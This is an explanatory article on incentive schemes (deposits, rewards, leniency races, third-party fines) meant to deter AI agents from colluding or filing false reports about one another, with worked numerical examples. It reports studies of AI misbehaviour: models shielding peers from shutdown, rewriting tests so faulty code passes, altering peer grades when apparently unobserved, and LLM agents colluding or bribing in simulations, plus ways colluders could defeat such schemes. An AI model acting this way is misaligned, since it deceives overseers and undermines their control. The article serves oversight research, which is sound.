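# Incentive Schemes That Deter Collusion and False Reports Among AI Agents

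## Agents that report on one another, and why they might lie

An incentive scheme for reports is a rule, announced in advance, that ties what an agent gains or loses to what it reports about another agent. Such rules are studied in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. Economists developed them with employees, auditors and members of price-fixing cartels in mind. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with some independence. They write code, run experiments and trade, often in groups, and one agent may see what another has done long before any human does.

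The *principal* is the person, organisation or system that collects reports and sets payments. The *subject* is the agent whose conduct is in question, and the *reporter* is the agent that observes the subject and reports to the principal. Suppose a software company has one agent repair a faulty program and a second agent review the repair. The company is the principal, the repairing agent is the subject, and the reviewer is the reporter. The subject can do the work, or it can cheat by rewriting the tests so that the faulty program passes them. The reporter reads the change and forms an impression, called its *signal*, of whether the subject cheated. The signal may be wrong, because an odd edit to a test file can have a good reason and a careful cheat may leave nothing that looks odd.

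The reviewer may see the doctored tests but keep silent, or even praise the work, because the agent under review is its partner. It may also see honest work but allege cheating because that agent is a rival for the next assignment. Both are *fabricated reports*, since each contradicts the reviewer's own signal. If a reviewer honestly misreads an innocent edit as cheating, its report is mistaken but not fabricated, and payments cannot correct the mistake because the reviewer is already reporting what it saw.

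AI agents have both protected and reported each other without being paid to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 24 of 100 agents refused to join peers who were cheating on mathematics problems and took steps such as alerting others or filing bug reports.

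A principal that can inspect an agent directly may have less need for reports from its peers. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI systems that report misconduct inside AI companies, acknowledges that automated monitoring might have caught the problem anyway, and that if the wrongdoer is an AI, its developers can for now examine and correct it directly. The essay adds that this could change once AI systems can detect and resist correction, and that someone may have compromised the monitor or the team that runs it. Peer reports can also save money, because a company that runs millions of agent tasks cannot investigate each one in depth, and a reviewer that has already read the work has information the company would otherwise have to pay to get.

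### Why the simplest rules fail

Under a flat fee, the company gives the reviewer 5 points for every report, whatever the report says. A reviewer that saw cheating earns the same 5 points whether it discloses the cheating or hides it. Because the fee gives it no reason to lie or to tell the truth, any other incentive decides what it does, such as the effort of reading the change closely or a favour from the subject worth a single point.

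If the principal replaces the fee with a bounty of 10 points per accusation and pays nothing for a clean report, a reviewer that saw honest work earns 10 points by lying and 0 by telling the truth. It will accuse every subject, so the principal learns nothing from its reports. If the principal pays a bonus for clean reports instead, the reviewer will call all work clean, which is equally uninformative. Paying two reviewers whenever they agree does not help either, because both can say "good" every time without opening the file.

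Language models have noticed that bounties can reward false reports. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered several models a share of a $100 pool for evidence of their own misalignment (goals or habits at odds with what their developers intended), with larger shares for more important and compelling evidence. The models were reporting on themselves rather than on other agents, but the incentive to fabricate is the same. Claude Sonnet 4 denied being misaligned and remarked that the offer gave it a reason to fabricate. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a share, listed its own interest in the bounty among its faults, and warned of a flood of claims crafted to persuade. Most of the models turned the money down. The test shows that models of 2025 could recognize the incentive to fabricate, but it used only five samples per model and a small prize, so it is weak evidence of how they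 would respond to a larger one.

An obvious way to deter false reports is to pay only for accusations that are verified. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) describe such a scheme, a "bounty pool", in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. An agent that flags a suspicious pattern in another's behaviour is paid only after a human or automated overseer verifies the flag. They warn that agents might learn to file false reports against competitors, that their evidence may consist of summaries or probabilistic claims that are hard to validate, and that the work of checking false flags could overwhelm the system. Most schemes in this field differ in how much they rely on the principal to check reports, if at all.

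### The vocabulary

*Ground truth* is independent knowledge of what happened that someone can use to check a report. For example, a company's log of every edit to the test files supplies ground truth if it settles whether the subject tampered with them. For some conduct, there may be no ground truth. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leaves open whether anyone can define a reasonable ground truth even for when a report is appropriate.

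A scheme is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice, given what the others are assumed to do. For example, a car insurer sells a cheap policy under which the driver pays the first part of any damage, and a more expensive one that covers everything. With the right prices, careless drivers choose full coverage because they expect to crash. The insurer can then identify them by their choice, even though they would have denied being careless on a questionnaire.

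The strength of the guarantee depends on what it assumes about the other agents. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. Compared with bidding 100, bidding more changes the result only when the bidder wins at a price above 100, and bidding less changes it only when the bidder loses a painting they could have bought for less than 100. So the bidder should bid 100 whatever the others bid.

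A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a weaker guarantee. Each agent has private information, and its strategy is best on average, given its beliefs about what the others know and provided they keep to their own strategies. Suppose the winner of the auction now pays its own bid. No bid is then best regardless of what the rivals do. But suppose there are two bidders, whose private values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the second always bids half its value. If the first values the painting at v and bids b (up to 50), it wins with probability 2b/100 and then gains v − b. Its expected gain is the product of the two, which is largest at b = v/2. Each bidder's best reply to a rival that bids half its value is therefore to do the same, so neither can gain on average by changing its strategy.

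A reporter can ignore what other reporters do if honesty is a dominant strategy. But if honesty is only a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, it is best as long as the others are honest too, and the same scheme may have a second equilibrium in which everyone lies or nobody checks the behavior they are meant to report on.

Neither guarantee covers agents that make arrangements with each other. A *side payment* is a transfer between agents outside the scheme, such as cash a builder gives an inspector to overlook a missing beam. *Collusion* is agreement or tacit coordination among agents to raise their joint payoff at the principal's expense, and a scheme is *collusion-proof* if no group of agents gains jointly by coordinating its reports. Suppose that when a reporter makes a true accusation, the subject loses 30 points and the reporter earns 10. Acting alone, the reporter does best to accuse. But the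 subject can offer the reporter 20 points for silence, which leaves each of them 10 points better off than an accusation would. The scheme is therefore not collusion-proof, even though it rewards honesty.

Agents can also collude by making reports that are all true. Idowu and colleagues mention agents that take turns breaking a rule and reporting the violation to collect the rewards.

### What an AI agent can be paid

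Agents earn no wages, so *payment* here means whatever the scheme gives or takes away based on reports. The most direct form is training reward, the number a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken a model's behaviour. Payment can also be a change in an evaluation score or trust score. Idowu and colleagues describe platforms on which agents with low trust scores are less likely to be chosen for valuable transactions, and they list sanctions that remove tools, communication channels or the right to take part. The scheme can also raise or cut an agent's budget of computing time, or the principal can promise resources. When Finlinson and West asked their two claimants how to spend the winnings, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose computing resources to test itself for bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a donation to alignment research.

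These payments work in different ways. A training reward shapes the agent's policy, which determines how it acts in each situation. The agent need not understand the scheme, believe it is real or want anything. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Chica and others of pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that updates its estimate of each action's reward and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. Without intervention, the programs learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers penalised any program that priced above the market average, the measured level of collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

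Training instils errors in the payment rule just as reliably. An agent that received a bounty for each accusation over many training cases would learn to accuse habitually, without ever reasoning about bounties. Training does let the principal check every report, because it can build cases whose answers it already knows. But good behaviour in those cases may not carry over to real ones. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models in the peer-preservation experiments graded a peer accurately when they appeared to think humans were watching, and altered the scores when they did not.

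An agent's response to an offer depends on what it believes about the offer. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual assumptions: the AI finds the humans credible, it thinks they could detect whether it complied, and the compensation is large enough. Credibility may be the hardest of these to establish. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, points out that an AI is not a legal person and cannot rely on the courts to enforce a contract. It suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold donations earmarked for a particular AI's interests. It also notes that an agent that makes a deal in one conversation will by default not remember it in the next. The principal can put a summary of the deal into later prompts or train the model on documents about it, though the second option makes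 the offer partly a form of training. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can verifiably complete soon over long-term promises. For a reporting scheme, that would mean paying promptly and visibly.

In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, says an AI's inner experience does not matter as long as the AI acts as if it can make deals. That seems right here, because the theory of incentives requires only that behaviour change with payment. But there is little evidence so far that offers change an AI's behaviour. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and, if it did, direct up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than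 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. For now, a scheme that depends on small differences in the size of an incentive is more reliable when the incentive is a training reward.

Another problem with fines and deposits is that they deter only if the agent, or whoever runs it, is still there to bear the penalty. This problem hardly arises with people, but Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can take a sanctioned model, alter it slightly and redeploy it under a new name with a clean record.

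### The running example

In the earlier example of the repairing agent and its reviewer, the repairing agent is the subject of the review, and it cheats with probability 0.2. The reviewer receives a signal that is either "bad" or "good". The signal is "bad" with probability 0.8 if the subject cheated and 0.1 if it did honest work. The reviewer then reports "bad", which accuses the subject, or "good", which clears it. The example assumes that the principal and the reviewer both know these probabilities, which in practice they would have to estimate.

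What should the reviewer believe after seeing "bad"? By Bayes' rule, it divides the probability that the subject cheated and looked bad by the total probability of looking bad:

P(cheated | "bad") = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

After "good" the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.76, or about 0.05. A second version of the example keeps the reviewer exactly as accurate but makes cheating rarer, with probability 0.05. The belief after "bad" is then

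P(cheated | "bad") = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

Counting cases makes the difference easier to see.

| Probability of cheating | Signal | Cases per 1,000 | Cheated | Honest | Belief that the subject cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "bad" | 240 | 160 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | "good" | 760 | 40 | 720 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | "bad" | 135 | 40 | 95 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | "good" | 865 | 10 | 855 | 0.01 |

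When several reviewers look at the same repair, we assume that each receives a signal with these probabilities and that, given whether the subject cheated, the signals are independent. Copies of a single model would probably violate this assumption, because they tend to misread the same things.

In the second version, most "bad" signals come from honest subjects because they far outnumber the cheats. A reviewer that sees "bad" and reports it is being honest, but the subject is innocent about 70% of the time. If the principal pays the reviewer only for being right about the subject, the reviewer does better by reporting "good" against its own signal, and the principal never hears about the 40 cheats that the reviewer picked up in every 1,000 cases.

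## Rewards and deposits when a report can be checked

In the second version of the example, the reviewer did not report its "bad" signals because the company paid it only for being right, and "good" was right more often. If the company can check accusations afterwards, for example by having an engineer read the log of edits to the test files, it can make even a doubtful accusation worth reporting by paying the reviewer a reward for each one the engineer confirms. To discourage invented accusations, the company also takes a *deposit* from the reviewer before hearing an accusation, and returns the deposit only if the engineer agrees.

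### How large a deposit deters a lie

Call the reward r and the deposit d. No check is perfect, so let e be the probability that the company accepts a false accusation. An agent that knows its subject did honest work and accuses it anyway gains r with probability e and loses d with probability 1 − e. On average it gains

e·r − (1 − e)·d,

so the lie loses money when

d > r·e / (1 − e).

With a reward of 100 points and a check that lets through 5% of false accusations, the deposit must exceed 100 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 points. This small deposit is enough because an agent that lies forfeits it, on average, 19 times for each time it wins the reward. The deposit must exceed 25 points if the check lets through 20% of false accusations, and 100 points if it lets through half.

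The reviewer in the running example is never certain that the subject is innocent, however. Even after a "good" signal, the subject cheated with probability 0.053, in which case an accusation made against the signal would happen to be true. Suppose the engineer confirms every true accusation. The company then accepts an accusation from a reviewer that saw "good" with probability

0.053 × 1 + 0.947 × 0.05 = 0.10,

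which is twice the error rate of the check. With 0.10 in place of e, the deposit must exceed 11.1 points. A company that looked only at how often its engineer makes mistakes would set the deposit too low, because a dishonest reviewer can also gamble on the subject's guilt.

### How large a deposit silences an honest reporter

A reviewer that reports truthfully puts its deposit at risk too. Let a be the probability, as the reviewer sees it, that the company will accept its accusation. Accusing pays on average when a·r is greater than (1 − a)·d, which means

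a > d / (r + d).

A larger deposit, relative to the reward, therefore requires a reviewer to be more confident before it accuses. The reviewer needs more than a 50% chance that the company will accept the accusation if the deposit equals the reward, and more than a 75% chance if the deposit is three times the reward.

After a "bad" signal in the first version of the example, the reviewer believes that the subject cheated with probability 2/3. The probability a that the engineer confirms an accusation is slightly higher, at 0.68, because there is a small chance that the engineer wrongly confirms a false one. The reviewer will therefore accuse as long as the deposit is below 216 points. In the second version, where cheating is rarer, the same signal gives a = 0.33, and the deposit limit falls to about 50 points.

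| Probability of cheating | Chance of acceptance after "good" | Chance of acceptance after "bad" | Deposits that make honesty pay, for a reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 11.1 to 216 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 6.5 to 50 |

A deposit of 25 points produces honest reports in both versions. A deposit of 100 works in the first version, but in the second it stops the reviewer from reporting, so the company again misses the 40 cheats per 1,000 cases that the reviewer noticed. But with the smaller deposit and a cheating rate of 0.05, the engineer has to look at 135 honest accusations per 1,000 cases, 95 of them mistaken.

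These ranges also depend on how often the engineer confirms true accusations. If careful cheats leave so little evidence that the engineer confirms only 60% of true accusations, the upper limit in the second version drops from 50 to 27 points. If the engineer confirmed true and false accusations equally often, honest reviewers and liars would face the same odds, and no deposit could deter liars without also deterring honest reviewers.

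Economists have reached similar conclusions about human informants. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) model how rewards interact with penalties for false reports and with court errors. They find that informants who risk severe retaliation need larger rewards, that larger rewards call for tougher penalties for false reports, and that reward programmes need a sufficiently precise legal system. Larger rewards also call for larger penalties in the condition above, where doubling r doubles the smallest d that deters a lie. In a VoxEU summary of the research, the economists add that false reports have not been a major problem for reward programmes in the United States. That is encouraging, but a person who lies to an American agency risks prosecution, and an AI agent can produce a thousand accusations at almost no cost.

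Only the reward, not the deposit on accusations, deters a reviewer from hiding what it saw, by raising the bribe a subject must offer for its silence. In the first version, with a deposit of 25, a reviewer that saw "bad" expects to gain about 60 points by accusing, so the subject must offer more than 60 to keep it quiet.

### Confession as a race

The agent with the best evidence of misconduct often took part in it. Suppose the repairing agent and the reviewer agree that the repairing agent will doctor the tests and the reviewer will approve them. Each stands to gain 30 points. The company cannot discover the plan without help, but it can verify a confession, and it fines each guilty agent 100 points.

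Under a *leniency* programme, the first participant to confess escapes the fine. Competition authorities use such programmes against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a cartel of European truck makers. The European Commission fined the cartel €2.93 billion in 2016, but one member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

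The table gives one agent's payoff in the example. An agent that confesses gives up its 30 points, because the company stops the plan. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| The agent's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 30 | −100 |
| Confess, for immunity only | 0 | −50 |
| Confess, for immunity and the partner's fine | 100 | 0 |

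When the company offers only immunity, an agent does best to stay silent if it trusts its partner and to confess if it expects its partner to confess. If it thinks its partner will confess with probability q, silence is worth 30(1 − q) − 100q on average and confession is worth −50q, so confession is better once q exceeds 0.375. If the company raises the fine to 1,000, a 6% chance that the partner will confess is enough. A heavy fine can therefore break up the arrangement even when the company has no chance of uncovering it on its own.

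People respond to leniency in much this way. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) found in a laboratory experiment that when the first to report received immunity, the size of the fine was the main influence on whether cartels formed. High fines strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them itself. The paper attributes this mostly to distrust, the fear that a partner will report.

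If the company also gives the confessor its partner's fine, an agent no longer needs to trust its partner to be better off confessing. Confessing earns it 100 rather than 30 if the partner stays silent, and 0 rather than −100 if the partner confesses. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* derives the general result that rewarding the first firm to report with the fines of all the others can deter cartels completely with finite fines. Programmes that only reduce or cancel the reporting firm's fine can also deter cartels, partly because they protect a firm that breaks with its partners.

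Leniency can also save money on investigations. Brisset and Peterle (2025) cite Motta and Polo (2003) among the theorists who showed that leniency reduces the number of cartels. Motta and Polo argued that when an authority has a tight budget and lacks important evidence, it can make sense to offer leniency even to firms already under investigation, because the authority can spend the money it saves on detecting other cartels. A company that oversees millions of agent tasks is in a similar position.

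In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) compared fines, leniency and rewards in one experiment. Participants played firms that sold similar but not identical goods and set prices over many rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. According to *Fines, Leniency, Rewards and Organized Crime*, the researchers varied the size of the fine and the probability that the authority would catch a cartel.

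Fines without leniency made cartels rarer but raised their prices, because participants used the fines to punish partners that undercut them, even at a cost to themselves. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. According to Spagnolo and colleagues (2009), participants systematically reported their cartels once the researchers offered rewards. The published version, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, adds that prices then fell to the competitive level. The researchers think culture may explain why results differed between Stockholm and Rome.

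One reason for caution about AI agents is that those built on language models can usually exchange any text, which gives them more ways to build trust. Brisset and Peterle write that leniency generally reduced collusion in earlier experiments that limited participants to messages about prices. They contrast these with more recent studies that allow free communication, and they describe the experimental evidence as less clear-cut than the theory.

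### "Breaking the Secret"

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards, deposits and the race to confess in a scheme for groups of AI-controlled robots and vehicles. Every agent pays an *honesty deposit* when it joins the system and gets it back when it leaves, unless the system's manager verifies that it colluded. A member of a colluding group can report the others and collect their deposits, so in a group of n agents with a deposit of D each, the reward is (n − 1)·D.

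To make a report, an agent must put up a *reporting deposit*, also of size D, which it loses if the manager rejects the report. The report must come before the group acts, so that no agent can profit from the collusion and then collect a reward for exposing it. The manager accepts the report if the accused then behave as the reporter predicted. If several members report, only the first to submit a valid report receives the reward.

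The scheme also hides the reporter from its partners. The agent signs its report with a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves someone in a group signed a message without revealing who. It collects the reward at a single-use address. It also forfeits its honesty deposit, as the agents it accused do, so to an onlooker it looks like another colluder the manager has punished. The reward covers this loss. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and release money automatically, handle the payments.

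The deposit must be large enough to make reporting worth more than colluding. Suppose an agent makes a profit of u on each task and there are M tasks. If n colluders take every task for themselves, each earns M·u/n. The reward is at least as large when

(n − 1)·D ≥ M·u/n.

This condition is hardest to satisfy with two colluders, when it requires D ≥ M·u/2. Liu and colleagues claim that with a deposit of at least this size, every rational agent does better by reporting than by colluding, whatever the others do, so collusion cannot last.

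The researchers tested the scheme in a simulation in which ten agents chose tasks from a shared pool over 1,000 time steps and earned 100 points per task. Between two and five agents colluded, either by monopolizing the tasks and dividing up access among themselves or by having one agent physically block the others. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of the tasks. Blocking by a group of two cut this to 62.3%. Monopolizing raised it slightly, to between 71.7% and 73.5%, but left the agents outside the group worse off. When one colluder reported, the completion rate returned to about 70.5% for every group size. The researchers fixed the number of reporters in advance for these runs, so they did not test whether an agent would choose to report.

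The runs that varied the honesty deposit are better evidence on that point. With no deposit, all agents colluded. When the models answered with as little randomness as possible, collusion fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With moderate randomness, DeepSeek's rate dropped below 5% only at 2,500. At the highest randomness setting, collusion came close to zero for all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. The third model, ChatGPT-5.4, still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 500.

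Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the scheme one at a time. Without the reward for reporting, ChatGPT's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%, and DeepSeek's rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

In a small physical test, two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to obstruct the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the models declared they would not collude, and several looked for chances to report.

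### Weaknesses in the argument

Collusion nearly vanished at a deposit of 4,000, far below what the proof requires. The simulation had 1,000 tasks worth 100 points each, so the required deposit would be 50,000 if the tasks cost nothing to perform. A deposit of 1,000 would be enough only if an agent's profit on each task were at most 2 points. The proof is conservative, because it assumes that colluders take every task and that a reporter gives up all its other income. Even so, the models were evidently not doing the calculation in the proof. They may have responded only to the mention of a penalty, and a model trained to maximize its payoff might respond differently.

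The proof that reporting is best whatever the others do also has a flaw. It assumes that every agent that reports receives (n − 1)·D, but the scheme pays only the first. Suppose there are three colluders with deposits of 1,000. An agent that reports alone gains 2,000. If all three report, each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1,000, which averages to zero. That is still better than staying silent while a partner reports, which loses 1,000. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that a large enough deposit can make silent collusion unattractive. However, an agent confident of reporting first could gain by luring others into a plan in order to report them.

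Colluders can narrow down who reported them even if the cryptography works, because a report made before the group acts has to come from someone who knows the plan. In a group of five, each colluder that did not report has only four suspects, and in a group of two it has one. The reporter is therefore easier to identify than Liu and colleagues' figure for ten agents implies, which is about 10%, the same as a random guess. When anonymity was removed, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85%, and this may be a better guide to how pairs would behave than the results for the full scheme.

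Colluders can use deposits of their own to keep one another silent. Liu and colleagues consider a group in which each member leaves a stake with an intermediary and loses it by reporting. Reporting no longer pays if the stake exceeds (n − 1)·D, where n is the number of colluders and D is the honesty deposit. With three colluders and honesty deposits of 1,000, a stake of just over 2,000 is enough. They argue that the group cannot confiscate the stake if it does not know who reported.

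The group can punish a reporter without knowing who it is. Its members can agree that they all lose their stakes whenever the manager punishes the group. A smart contract could enforce this by detecting the confiscation of their honesty deposits, which is visible from outside. The reporter would then lose its stake along with everyone else. The proof rules this out only by assuming that the reward exceeds any stake the group might demand, but the group can choose the stake after it learns the reward. In practice, the colluders are limited by how much they can afford to stake and by whether the principal controls their accounts.

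Liu and colleagues also assume that the manager can tell true reports from false ones. In the runs with false accusations, each group had one genuine reporter and two liars, and the manager always verified exactly one report. Each liar earned about 6,000 points, compared with 7,000 for an honest agent, a loss equal to its deposit. The simulation shows that lying fails when the check never makes a mistake.

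When the check does make mistakes, a larger deposit does not help, because the reward grows in step with it. If a liar names a group of n agents that includes itself, it gains (n − 1)·D with probability e and loses D with probability 1 − e. The lie loses money only if

e·(n − 1)·D < (1 − e)·D, which means e < 1/n.

Under this scheme, the size of the deposit does not affect whether a false report loses money. A false report about a group of two loses money if the manager accepts fewer than half of such reports, but one that implicates all ten agents loses money only if the manager accepts fewer than one in ten. Liars therefore do better by accusing more agents at once. The company could prevent this by requiring a reporting deposit that rises with the number of agents accused.

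Judging a report by whether its prediction comes true is also a problem if colluders learn of the report and abandon their plan, because the manager then sees only honest behaviour and takes the reporter's deposit. Liu and colleagues answer that the reporter would then receive the stakes of the partners that withdrew. This works only if the colluders set up such stakes and agreed to pay them out in that event. A principal with access to messages or logs could instead verify that the agents made the plan, whether or not they carried it out.

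### Agents that take turns, start afresh or do not know they are colluding

Some of the problems that Idowu and colleagues raise are more serious for AI agents than for firms. One is the risk that colluders take turns confessing. If the reward consists entirely of the other colluders' deposits, the group neither gains nor loses money when a member confesses. For example, if three agents each deposit 1,000 and one confesses, the other two lose 2,000 in total and the confessor receives it. By taking turns over many rounds, the agents can collude without paying any net penalty and keep whatever they earned before each confession.

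Human participants in a laboratory experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) also formed a cartel and reported it in every round when leniency was too generous. The rule that a late report earns nothing removes the profit from taking turns, if the principal can tell when the damage began. Each round would also cost the agents money if the principal kept part of the confiscated deposits. Idowu and colleagues recommend rewards high enough to break up collusion, but not so high that reporting becomes the most profitable thing an agent can do.

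Deposits greatly reduce the earlier problem of sanctioned agents returning under a new name. The principal already holds an agent's deposit when the agent breaks the rules, so it does not need to find the agent again. An agent that comes back under another name must pay a new deposit before it gets any work. In training, the principal can subtract the deposit from the agent's score at the start of each task and restore it at the end, so the agent needs neither a lasting identity nor a memory of earlier tasks.

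A deposit protects the principal only up to its value, so an agent that can gain more from a single act may still cheat and disappear. New agents also have nothing to deposit. If the developer pays the deposit, the developer bears the loss, and the agent's behaviour will change only if the developer changes it or the agent cares about the developer's money. Deposits also do not solve the problem of one developer running several agents under different names. If the developer suspects that someone is about to expose them, it can have one agent report the others first and recover their deposits.

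Idowu and colleagues also object that an agent may take part in collusion without representing it internally. An agent that learned by trial and error to keep prices high may never have made an agreement or exchanged a message. Offering it immunity for a confession would achieve nothing, because it could not recognize anything it had done as collusion.

### Protection for the first agent to break ranks

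In *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, Banerjee (2023) proposes a rule for pricing programs that does not require a report. Sellers on an online platform can keep prices high if each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war. Under the *two-stage price-drop rule*, the platform promises to protect the seller that undercuts first. Idowu and colleagues classify this as a form of leniency, with the price cut replacing the confession.

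Suppose a seller cuts its price from 8 to 6 and sells 20 units, which brings in 120. Its rivals retaliate by cutting their prices to 4. The seller keeps its price at 6 while they do so, then follows them down to 4 and sells 12 units, which brings in 48. The platform adds 6 per unit, so the seller's revenue is again (4 + 6) × 12 = 120. The platform pays only if the rivals retaliate, the seller keeps its price within the range its rivals have set, and the seller sells no more than it did after its first cut. Without the price condition, the seller could save on production by selling a single unit and letting the platform make up nearly all the revenue.

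Retaliation also costs the rivals money, so they have no reason to retaliate once it cannot hurt their target. Each seller then wants to be the first to undercut, so they all drop to the competitive price at once. Banerjee proves that, for a broad class of cartel strategies, this is the only equilibrium in which every seller's plan is also its best choice at each later stage. The platform never has to pay, but it must be able to commit to paying. It only needs to know prices and quantities, so the rule does not depend on a judgement about guilt.

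Banerjee tested a simplified version on pairs of Q-learning programs, which had costs of 1 and could charge between 1 and 2.1. The competitive price was 1.47. Without the rule, the programs learned to charge 1.69, a markup of 14.87% over the competitive price. Once the rule was in force, they settled at 1.59, a markup of 7.89%. These figures are averages over 108 simulations and leave out 20 others in which the programs did not converge or their prices cycled. The platform paid no top-ups in any of them. The rule removed about 47% of the markup, whereas the theorem implies it should remove all of it.

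The platform needs only a rough estimate of the sellers' costs to use the simplified version. The rule still removed about 28% of the markup when the estimate was 10% too low, and about 26% when it was 25% too high. It did better when the two sellers had different costs, reducing markups from about 11% to around 3%.

A related idea has worked with more complex programs. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), deep-learning sellers learned to punish rivals' price cuts and follow their price increases. The researchers then added a system that collected temporary commitments from buyers and assigned them to sellers willing to undercut rivals by enough. Prices fell because these sellers had less to lose from later punishment.

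Sellers might try to exploit the price-drop rule by staging two small price cuts and sharing the top-ups. Banerjee replies that such an agreement would violate antitrust law, so no court would enforce it and the seller that received the top-ups would keep them. But courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements either, and cartels survive because their members expect to deal with one another again. AI agents could enforce the sharing with a smart contract, and sellers with the same owner would not need an agreement.

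## Fines and rewards that involve a third party

In "Breaking the Secret", when one colluder reports the others, the deposits stay within the group, so agents that trust each other can share them out again. For misconduct to cost the group anything, the principal has to involve a *third party*, an agent or fund other than the subject and the reporter.

The principal can involve a third party in three ways. It can send the subject's fine to an outsider instead of the reporter, so that the reporter earns nothing by inventing an accusation. It can pay an outsider to report on the pair. Or it can let each report affect only other agents' payments, so that no agent has a stake in what it reports. However, an agent with no stake in its report is as cheap to bribe as a reviewer paid a flat fee.

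### What the pair gains together

Suppose the repairing agent gains 10 points by doctoring the tests, and the company fines it 40 points if the reviewer accuses it. For simplicity, assume the reviewer always sees whether the repairing agent cheated. The two agents can also pay each other freely and rely on each other's promises.

If the fine goes to the reviewer, a subject that gains 10 points by cheating and is then fined 40 ends up 30 points down, and the reviewer ends up 40 points ahead. Their combined gain is still 10, the same as if the reviewer had kept silent, and the reviewer can return the 40 points to the subject. A reviewer that is not an accomplice can earn 40 points by accusing a subject that did honest work, if the company takes the reviewer's word.

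If the fine goes to an outside fund, the reviewer earns nothing from an accusation, whether it is true or invented. The subject would give up to 40 points for the reviewer's silence, and the reviewer has no reason to refuse an offer of even 1 point.

The company can try to outbid the subject by adding a reward of r points for each accusation it confirms. The reward has to be at least 40 to match the largest bribe the subject would offer. But at that level the pair can do better by staging an offence: the subject cheats on purpose, the reviewer reports it, and they split a combined gain of 10 − 40 + r, or r − 30. Checking the accusation does not expose the plan, because the subject did cheat. Staging loses points only if r is below 30, so no reward prevents both bribery and staged offences.

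| Where the money goes | Pair's total if the subject cheats and the reviewer is silent | Pair's total if the reviewer accuses | Reviewer's gain from an invented accusation that the company believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine to the reviewer | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Fine to an outside fund | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| Fine to an outside fund, reward r to the reviewer | 10 | r − 30 | r |

A larger fine does not help. If the gain from cheating is g and the fine is F, the reward must be at least F to outbid a bribe and less than F − g to discourage staging. Raising F raises both limits by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change.

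More elaborate questions do not help either. Whatever the company asks the two agents, and however it pays them for their answers, some combination of answers earns the pair the highest total. They can give those answers whether or not the subject cheated, so cheating always leaves them 10 points better off. Payments based only on the pair's reports therefore cannot deter a pair that trades freely. Checking accusations does not change this if the pair can avoid the check by not accusing anyone.

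### Costly bribes and outside witnesses

In practice, agents can rarely transfer value to each other without losing some of it. Suppose half of every bribe is lost, perhaps because the subject repays the reviewer in favours that are worth less to the reviewer than the subject gives up to provide them. The subject will still give up at most 40 points, but only 20 of them reach the reviewer. A reward of 21 is then larger than any bribe the reviewer could receive, and the pair still loses at least 9 points by staging an offence. If a share k of each bribe arrives, the reward must lie between 40k and 30, which is possible when more than a quarter of the bribe is lost.

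An agent cannot transfer its training reward to another agent, which helps the principal somewhat. It can only return a favour, for example with a lenient review in a later task. But this protection disappears if the developer trains both agents on their combined score. The learning algorithm then reinforces any behaviour that raises the total, so the agents behave as if they could transfer reward to each other without loss, even if neither has ever offered a bribe.

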